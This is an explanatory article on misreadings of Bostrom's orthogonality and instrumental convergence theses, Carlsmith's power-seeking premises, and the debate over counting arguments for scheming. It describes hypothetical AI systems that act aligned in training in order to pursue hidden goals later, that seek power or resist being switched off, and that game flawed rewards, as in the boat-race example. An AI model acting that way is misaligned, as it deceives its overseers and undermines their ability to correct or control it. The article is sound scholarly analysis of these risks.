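# Common misreadings of orthogonality, instrumental convergence and related AI risk arguments

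## The risk argument and what counts as misreading it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both theses and gave them their best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

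Much of the case that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous depends on these two claims, but neither is a prediction that machines will harm people. Those who fear such harm add premises about what engineers will build and how well anyone will control it, and the resulting argument is now standard. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review it as the "Problem of Power-Seeking", the argument that under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals.

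Some critics reject the argument because of claims they have wrongly read into it, and some supporters defend claims stronger than its reasoning supports. Readers need to know the argument, starting with its vocabulary, to tell these mistakes from real disagreement.

### Basic terms

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as most people want the company of their friends. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

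Bostrom uses *intelligence* narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whether or not the ends are good. A burglar who studies a household's habits for a month and leaves no trace is highly intelligent in this sense. Bostrom chose this sense because it is the most relevant for working out what a system would do. The choice is open to dispute. Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the risk argument is flawed because it uses the word ambiguously. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument survives their criticism.

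A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far outperforms humans in what Bostrom later called "virtually all domains of interest". A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms humans only at arithmetic. A superintelligence would also have to outperform accountants at tax planning and diplomats at negotiation.

*Misalignment* means that a system has goals its makers did not intend or would not want. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes it from incompetence by comparing an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who competently steals from the company. Likewise, a trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is not misaligned. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, so calling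 a system misaligned does not indicate how dangerous it is.

Misalignment can arise in two ways:

- *Specification failure*, also called outer misalignment, occurs when the goal or reward that people wrote down was not what they wanted. Carlsmith cites an AI system that earned reward for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks again and again.
- *Inner misalignment* occurs when training produces a goal different from the one it was meant to instil. Suppose a green arrow marks the exit of every maze used in training. The system could learn to look for green arrows, and would then follow an arrow away from the exit in a new maze.

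A *consequentialist agent* chooses actions by comparing their expected outcomes. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a commuter gives 10 to arriving on time and dry, 6 to arriving on time and wet, and 0 to arriving late. Cycling always gets her there on time but carries a 50% chance of rain, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The bus keeps her dry but is late 30% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7, and she cycles. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, stresses that modelling an agent this way implies nothing about what it wants, since the model fits any ranking of outcomes.

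A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions. Engineers use it to train an agent or to define its task, but it need not describe what the agent comes to want, just as someone playing a video game can score points without caring about them.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which each point is a logically possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that agents can "freely vary" along both axes, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". He says "more or less" because a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

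Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is about the means to an agent's goals. He argues that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, unchanged final goals, improved thinking, better technology, and resources.

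Bostrom uses each thesis to block a comforting inference. He uses orthogonality against the inference that a machine smarter than us will surely also be wise and kind. We "cannot blithely assume", he writes, that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, humility or concern for others. People might build one that does, but it is no less possible to build one whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

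The other inference is that a machine with a harmless goal will behave harmlessly. Someone may accept that the pi machine is possible but see no reason to fear it, since calculating decimals hurts no one. Bostrom uses instrumental convergence to argue that, in many situations, such a machine would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. Humans might be threats, and they are made of matter the machine could use. Bostrom allows that people could arrange things so that cooperation is the machine's best way to get more decimals, but it would then behave well only as long as that arrangement lasted.

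Bostrom thinks we can predict an AI system's behavior even if its goals can vary as widely as orthogonality implies. An observer may know what goal competent designers built in, or may know that the system is a copy of a human mind and has probably inherited human motives. An observer who knows neither can still use instrumental convergence and ask which means would serve nearly any goal.

Both theses could be true in a world where every AI system is safe, because engineers might reliably give their systems good goals. The theses therefore don't imply a catastrophe without further premises.

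### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith sets out the most widely discussed full version of the risk argument. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. Carlsmith uses *existential catastrophe* to mean, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

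The table lists each premise under Thorstad's short label. Every premise concerns the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Thesis that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Neither |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Neither |
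| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Both |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Convergence |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Neither, as Bostrom words them |
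| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Orthogonality, in part |

The figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises.

Carlsmith's premises about possibility and incentives are unrelated to the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. He supports the first premise with forecasts of AI progress, and the second mainly with the usefulness of systems that can plan, for example in running a company or a series of experiments. A reader who thinks such systems are a century away can accept everything in Bostrom's 2012 paper and still reject Carlsmith's first premise.

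Both theses bear on how difficult alignment is. Tarsney explains that, given orthogonality, making a system capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. Convergence makes the designers' task harder because, as Thorstad reconstructs the reasoning, it is difficult to find a useful goal for which power would not be valuable. But the theses show only that good goals do not arise automatically. How much work it takes to instill them is an engineering question, and Tarsney, who defends a form of convergence, is unsure whether that work will be hard.

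The power-seeking premise relies most heavily on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only one during certain storms. The system is misaligned, and people may get hurt, but it doesn't try to gain power or resist correction. Convergence is the argument's reason to expect that a system with flawed goals would seek power. Bostrom's 2012 paper has little explicit discussion of power, as Tarsney notes. Later writers used "power" to cover survival, resources and the other instrumental goals.

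Bostrom's convergence claim does not establish the premise that AI would disempower humanity, because it leaves open how much power an agent would pursue and whether people could stop it. Carlsmith's estimate for this premise depends instead on how fast capabilities grow and how people respond to early failures. Thorstad argues that the premise needs a much stronger convergence claim than Bostrom's.

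Orthogonality is relevant again to the last premise because, if all highly intelligent minds came to share good goals, losing power to them might do the future little harm. Carlsmith doubts that the rightness of good goals would lead machines to converge on them. He also observes that Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, so intelligence and goals could still be strongly linked in practice.

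### Misreadings, overstated versions and substantive objections

A *misreading* rejects or defends an argument while attributing to it a claim that its author neither makes nor needs. For example, Bostrom never claimed that intelligence makes agents ruthless. A reader who argues that he must be wrong because her cleverest colleagues are also her kindest has misread him, even if she is right about her colleagues.

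An *overstated version* is a claim that some supporters do make but that is stronger than the author's arguments support. For example, a speaker might tell a student society that, given orthogonality, a superintelligence's goals will be a random draw and therefore almost certainly hostile. A student might reply that engineers choose the training data and test the results, so the goals will be far from random. The student has a good objection to the speaker and has not misread anyone, but the objection does not affect Bostrom's thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism discussion forum, quotes a real example, a paper by Denkenberger and colleagues that describes an AI's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom.

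A *substantive objection* is a reason to doubt a claim that the argument makes and needs. An engineer might grant that staying switched on would help an AI achieve nearly any goal, but argue that years of training to accept shutdown will outweigh this incentive. She understands the power-seeking premise and disputes it, and only evidence can settle whether she is right. Thorstad makes a related objection, using himself as an example. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

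The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses it as highly unrealistic, on the ground that such scenarios assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. As a reply to Bostrom, this is a misreading. He claims only that such combinations of intelligence and values are possible, and he himself expects evolved creatures, even on other planets, to have motives related to food, injury and offspring. The same observation could support a substantive objection to the premise that alignment is difficult, if there were reason to think that the AI systems people build must also acquire their values along with their knowledge, and that those values would be good.

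Critics who allege a misreading also have to say which text was misread, because different authors state the theses differently. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, treats orthogonality as a claim that "at least one possible agent" exists for a given goal, and adds a strong form, which says that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, drops Bostrom's talk of free variation and defends only the existence of highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal. Showing that a brilliant paperclip maximizer would need an unusually contorted mind would therefore refute Yudkowsky's strong form but not Armstrong's claim.

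Statements of instrumental convergence vary at least as much. Stephen Omohundro, whose 2008 papers Bostrom credits as pioneering, wrote of "basic drives" that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bales and colleagues state only that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Bostrom adds that many agents are likely to pursue them. Carlsmith limits his version to strategically aware planners with flawed objectives. He expects these systems to seek power by default and presents this as an empirical claim. The objection that agents often don't pursue useful things counts against Bostrom's and Carlsmith's claims, but not against the definition that Bales and colleagues give.

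## Orthogonality says what is possible, not what is likely

Bostrom assigns no probability to any combination of intelligence and goals. People often misread the orthogonality thesis as a forecast that advanced AI systems will probably have bad goals, or that their goals will be random and therefore almost certainly bad.

### The wording of the thesis

The words "in principle" limit Bostrom's thesis to what is possible, and his exceptions for very simple systems and for minds that want to be stupid are also about what is possible. Someone forecasting the goals of real systems would have listed other exceptions, such as goals that no customer would pay for.

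Bostrom writes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans, even if people knew how to build the intelligence.

Yudkowsky also calls orthogonality a statement about the space of possible designs, with no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maker or a nice AI. He uses it to argue that people can build a nice AI, but can also try and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. He contrasts this with views that treat the outcome as inevitable, such as the view that any AI will end up caring only about its own survival. A supporter who thinks orthogonality guarantees hostile machines therefore holds a view close to one he rejects.

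Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms of the thesis both concern what can exist. According to the weak form, if someone could work out how to pursue a goal, then some possible agent pursues it. He asks readers to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without being paid. The weak form doesn't cover a goal like making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because no payment would help anyone work out how to do that.

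The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything. It could be at least as good at making paperclips as a superintelligence that the aliens were paying to make them. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could stay devoted to paperclips only if it couldn't see how pointless they are, and this blindness limited its intelligence.

Neither form requires every design to suit every goal. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that pursues a reward signal and would be hard to adapt to care about making diamonds. Orthogonality requires only that some other design could have that goal.

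Suppose two companies build equally intelligent systems. The first company's training method produces friendly goals 99% of the time, and the second company's method produces them 5% of the time. This difference matters a great deal for safety, but the orthogonality thesis is equally true in both cases, because each method can produce highly intelligent systems with friendly goals and with unfriendly ones. The thesis would still be true if the first company reached 100%, as long as someone could have built an unfriendly system another way. To refute Bostrom's thesis, a critic would have to show that there are a great many goals that no highly intelligent agent could have, however it was built.

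### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong argues for the orthogonality thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, but he first concedes that it is false if "taken literally". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as impressing people who want the agent to be much less efficient. Others are so complicated that an agent might need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He excludes both kinds and defends the thesis for the rest.

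Armstrong starts with agents that nobody could build, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. Any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, so AIXI could pursue nearly any goal with the same skill. Armstrong then imagines such an agent designing a highly intelligent machine that could exist in our universe and would have the same goal as the agent. A critic who denies this has to claim that such a machine is impossible for some goals, and that even a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one.

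Armstrong next argues that people who could build human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals. They could copy any goal a human has ever had, including those of religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. Threats extend the range further, since a person with a gun to their head may work hard at almost any task without their intelligence changing. Armstrong suggests combining the threatener and the threatened in one program, where a simple component would measure progress towards a goal and punish the intelligent component if there was none.

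For superhuman AI, he relies partly on the idea of an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. This assumes that the oracle would answer accurately no matter what the questioner planned to do, but to reject the argument on that ground, a critic would have to argue that nobody could ever build such an oracle.

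Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it. Particular teams will build real AI systems with particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For these designers, he writes, the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. An engineer could build Armstrong's gunman into her program, but he gives no reason to expect that she will do so by accident.

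### Why readers take it for a forecast

The name is part of the trouble. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, but in statistics many people use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Sasha Cooper examined the confusion in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) and found that the most popular responses on a statistics question-and-answer site used the word in this statistical sense.

Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. This is much weaker than claiming that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in AI systems, which would mean that learning a system was highly intelligent gave no hint of whether its goals were good. Two traits can be correlated even when almost any combination of them is possible. For example, a child can have almost any combination of shoe size and reading ability, but children with bigger feet read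 better on average because they are older.

Both philosophers also use language that encourages the mistake. Bostrom refers at one point to "the independence of intelligence and final goals", and Armstrong summarizes the thesis as saying that the two are "independent of each other". Armstrong also opens with a list of scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian to vindictive, which is evidence about whether intelligence and ethics are correlated in real people.

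Cooper distinguishes three claims that people run together:

- Almost any goal could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be benign.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise.
- Intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so AI is extremely unlikely to have goals that suit humans.

Cooper considers the first claim trivially easy to defend, the second plausible but in need of its own evidence, and the third hard to defend. The complaint is that people argue for the first and then talk as if they had established the second or third.

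Cooper ran two small polls to find out how many people do this. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The results are inconclusive. Someone pointed out that respondents to the first poll might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither logically implies the other, which is close to what Bostrom meant. During the second, an early comment called the statistical reading clearly false, which probably discouraged people from choosing it. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis misunderstood it in this way.

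Cooper also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who described a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *What We Owe the Future* and wrote that an AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. That is a forecast, but the quoted passage does not mention orthogonality, so it is weak evidence that MacAskill misread the thesis. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, is a clearer case. According to Cooper, he explicitly understood the thesis as a claim about likelihood. If we have no specific reason to expect a sample from a tiny part of an enormous space, Miles asked, why "should we believe we will hit the target?" The question is reasonable, but Bostrom's thesis does not answer it.

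Bostrom did make one claim that bears on likelihood. He wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. This does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, and it counts against the idea that all goals are equally likely. The claim is plausible if programmers have to write goals by hand, since a count of sand grains is easier to define than human values, but it is less obviously true of systems that learn from examples. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* that nobody knows how to code a simple utility function into a general AI either.

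### Whether capability and goals develop separately

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it is compatible with different views about what training will produce. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares predict that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the arguments for this prediction are not rooted in evidence.

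It can help to ask how systems acquire their goals. The researcher Ben Garfinkel coined the name "process orthogonality thesis" for the claim that the process of giving a system capabilities and the process of giving it goals are orthogonal. In Ngo's more exact version, one process builds intelligence into the system and another, perhaps at the same time, builds in goals, and each could vary greatly without much affecting how well the other works. If this were true, a company could make its systems far more capable and still have all the work of giving them good goals left to do.

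Garfinkel doubts the claim. He uses "goal" loosely to mean whatever it is useful to think of a system as trying to do. Agents develop through a long series of changes, such as a programmer's edits, a learning algorithm's updates or genetic mutations, and he thinks many of these changes affect both goals and capabilities. His examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and the human brain. He accepts that some changes mainly affect one or the other. For example, adding a minus sign in the right place might make Deep Blue try to lose, although it would probably be worse at losing than it had been at winning.

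In the same discussion, a questioner pointed out that general learning methods have succeeded at many Atari games, which suggests that one way of building capability can serve many goals. Garfinkel agreed that some engineering, such as faster hardware, helps systems of all kinds. But he argued that each new system's goals and capabilities still take shape together during training.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher known for his work on inner misalignment, accepts part of this. He agrees with Ngo that a strong version of process orthogonality is wrong, because a system has to learn a goal that leads to good behavior in training. He still thinks capabilities could advance faster than alignment, and says much of the argument for expecting inner misalignment would fail if they could not. Ngo replied that the claim is somewhat true as a simplification, since some changes affect only capabilities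 or only alignment.

They therefore disagree mainly about degree. Even if Garfinkel is entirely right, that would not show that AI goals will be good. For example, a system that learns to solve mazes by following green arrows acquires its goal and its skill together, but the goal is still the wrong one.

### The counting argument

Some people try to predict an AI's goal directly from the range of possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning. A superintelligent AI will have some goal from a vast range, and only a tiny share of those goals are compatible with human survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training strongly favors this share, we should expect the AI's goal to lie outside it. Miles's question rests on the same reasoning, and researchers have counted reward functions similarly in mathematical work on power-seeking.

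Counting possible minds is a good way to argue that a mind with a certain property is possible. Yudkowsky notes that if a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one has the property has that many chances to be true. But to estimate how probable the property is, we must also know how likely training is to produce each mind.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith discussed in a report on scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training because this will help it pursue ulterior goals later. The argument is that a system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could earn it with almost any long-term goal. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so we should expect training to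 produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith himself prefers a looser version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are only a reason to give the possibility substantial weight.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A neural network that has learned to add must give particular answers to new problems, while one that has only memorized its training examples can give any answers. There are therefore far more possible memorizers, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

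They apply this to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 rules fit the training examples perfectly. The share of these rules that get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. But networks trained on these examples learn to solve new problems.

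Belrose and Pope also describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new cases. These networks usually had internal settings similar to those of the networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training ended at a network that was right on 98.5% of new cases.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability if we have no reason to favor any. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of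 the triangle depends on how they choose it:

- If they pick two random points on the circle and join them, it is 1/3.
- If they pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, it is 1/2.
- If they pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, it is 1/4.

All three methods treat some set of outcomes as equally likely, and the question has no answer until someone specifies the method. Likewise, how likely an AI is to have a particular goal depends on how it is trained. The post also gives a biological example. Of all possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small share would give it legs, but it is not hard for a selection process to produce them.

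Hubinger defends counting by objecting that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, many settings produce the same behavior, and simpler behavior corresponds to more settings. Someone who counted settings would therefore expect the network to learn addition, so the parallel with memorizing would fail. But they would still need to show that more settings lead to scheming than to honest behavior. Belrose calls this an empirical claim that could easily be false, and Hubinger admits that it is hard to connect facts about settings with traits such as deception.

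Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that very capable systems are a special case. A system that wanted only aardvarks and understood its situation would have a reason to give the right answers throughout training, so that it could pursue aardvarks later. Good performance would then be compatible with any goal, which is not true of a network learning to add. Byrnes grants that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against it. He also accepts that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

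Carlsmith defends his looser version with an example. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing else about Bob should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. If they then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, they know that counting failed to predict his leisure activity, but they have learned little about his taste in food. Carlsmith argues that, similarly, the fact that networks learn to generalize does not yet show that training disfavors schemers. He adds that direct evidence about what training favors could quickly outweigh any count.

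A commenter replying to Ngo makes a similar point with a loaded die marked with strange symbols. If a player thought that only one symbol was unlucky and then learns that all but one are unlucky, the player should become much more worried, even though the symbols are not equally likely. Ngo answers that Bostrom wrote only of "a wide range" of goals, and that nobody has shown that the vast majority of goals would lead to disaster. Ngo adds that people who know nothing about AI can draw on experience with earlier technology, which mostly does what its makers want. The commenter replies that such people could just as well compare AI to an invasive species.

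These replies support a modest use of counting. A person who knew nothing about training would be wrong to assume that an AI system will have good goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that a count is some evidence, but argues that it should carry less weight the less it reflects how people train these systems.

Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of one argument for scheming can't justify so low a figure, but they also give other reasons. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith replies that they leave out some arguments for scheming that don't simply restate the counting argument. Even if Belrose and Pope are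 right about scheming, a system can be misaligned without it, like the boat that circled to collect points.

Experiments are a better guide to what training is likely to produce than counts of the rules an agent could learn. One commenter on Belrose and Pope cites work by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A vast number of other rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. However, the agent was much too simple to scheme, so the experiment does not test Byrnes's argument about systems that understand they are in training.

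## Whether a more intelligent machine would choose better goals

A common reply to Bostrom is that anything intelligent enough to take over the world would also see that making paperclips is pointless. Myers and Everett describe a similar unspoken assumption in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, that AI systems will become more moral as they perform better. If the reply is right, no superintelligence could keep a goal like making paperclips, so the orthogonality thesis is false even as a claim about what is possible.

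People who say that a more intelligent machine would choose better goals can mean different things. Some misread Bostrom, either by assuming he must believe that no goal is really better than any other or by defining "intelligence" to include having sensible goals. Others raise substantive objections, arguing that a highly intelligent agent would discover which goals are good and adopt them, or that it could never have become intelligent without good values.

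### Moral relativism

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an agent can have. It does not rely on moral relativism, the view that no morality is better justified than any other. Readers may suppose that it does, because they expect that a superintelligence would notice if murder really is wrong. Even Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain the thesis as implying that "any goal is as good as any other". Yudkowsky states that orthogonality is not a claim that relativism is true, and that people who think a paperclip maximizer is possible are not praising paperclips.

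Yudkowsky explains this with the philosopher David Hume's observation that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "It is sunny outside" is a statement of fact, while "it is better to be outside" is not. Yudkowsky needs only the point that an agent can answer many factual questions without considering what is better, which is weaker than Hume's view that nobody can derive the second kind of statement from the first.

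A paperclip maximizer could choose its actions by answering only factual questions, such as which action would lead to the most paperclips. It could kill someone for her atoms without disagreeing with her about the value of human life, because it would never consider the question. Its behavior would therefore not be evidence about right and wrong, and someone who believes that murder is objectively wrong can accept the orthogonality thesis.

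Müller and Cannon suggest that supporters of the risk argument could rescue it by adopting relativism, but that they would then be unable even to discuss whether human extinction is bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He says he is very skeptical that objective moral truths exist, yet discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

### Definitions of intelligence

Some philosophers define intelligence or rationality so that only an agent with reasonable goals can have it. By this definition, a paperclip maximizer is unintelligent however well it plans. Yudkowsky replies that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, it doesn't matter for safety whether we call it intelligent.

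Suppose a machine can break into banks, design viruses and predict what its operators will do next, and it wants only paperclips. Saying that it is not intelligent would not change its plans or its chance of carrying them out. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong writes that "efficiency" would be a better term, because "intelligence" has too many connotations. The whole risk argument can be restated in terms of efficiency.

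A critic could raise a real objection by showing that an agent with unreasonable goals must also be worse at planning or prediction. She could not establish this by definition, because it is a claim about what such agents can do.

Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but when he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be intelligent. He could skillfully schedule all his operations for Tuesdays, and refuse an anesthetic that might leave him slightly sick on Wednesday.

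### Whether moral beliefs motivate

Hume also held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and that some desire is always necessary. If he was right, a machine could learn that its goal was worthless and simply not care. This supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not depend on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- Beliefs may be able to motivate, but an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. Parfit's man might feel some pull from the belief that pain is equally bad on every day, and still book the operation for Tuesday.
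- Certain beliefs may motivate by themselves, but an agent could be highly intelligent without acquiring them. Parfit's man might predict exactly how much Tuesday will hurt and never conclude that this is a reason to avoid it.
- Someone might build a system that is excellent at finding plans but has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it.

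Bostrom then supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and that they motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent might still be superb at prediction and planning but lack some faculty needed for full understanding. Parfit's man, for example, may lack a sensitivity to reasons that has nothing to do with his skill at scheduling.

Bostrom offers these as possibilities and does not prove any of them. But to refute the thesis, a critic has to rule out all of them, and calling indifference to Tuesdays obviously irrational is not enough.

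### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accuse supporters of the risk argument of using "intelligence" in two senses, rather than redefining the word themselves. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept the first only if "intelligence" means general intelligence like ours, and the second only if it means skill at achieving given goals. On their reading, the argument is invalid because its main term changes meaning between the premises.

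They then try using one sense of intelligence throughout. They see no reason to believe in orthogonality if both premises are about general intelligence. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a machine that exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too.

Müller and Cannon ask how the machine would become dangerous if both premises are about skill at achieving given goals. Existing programs play Go far better than any human but have no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, such a program would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is. They argue that a machine that could widen its view as the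 general does should also be able to question its goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They therefore deny the orthogonality thesis for any intelligence broad enough to be an existential threat, although they accept that a narrower machine could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

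Häggström replies that skill at achieving goals is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. The example of the general supports him, since she gives up a battle to win the war without asking whether she should be trying to win it.

He also finds the question of which thoughts the Go program could have ambiguous. The program could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it might not conclude that it is, because intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false when the number of wins is the same either way. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the program may agree with the claim but have no reason to care.

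To answer him, Müller and Cannon would have to show that an agent able to consider other goals would also come to want something else, because being able to consider a goal does not by itself give the agent a motive to adopt it.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why a superintelligence might not adopt better goals. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, might not bother to, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them and then not act on them. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can do whatever people can, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it is an open question how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, but he expects it would rarely change that goal.

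Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and since it still wants paperclips, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to. By that standard, it will usually keep the goal it has. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that people would die if he took it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) similarly distinguishes the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it.

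But people do seem to change their goals. Häggström suggests this is partly because we lack a clear view of our final goals. Dung suggests our most basic goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. Bostrom discusses people who don't particularly like children but decide to have a child because they expect to love it once it arrives. They may already want to become people who care about someone in that way, in which case an existing goal leads them to the new one.

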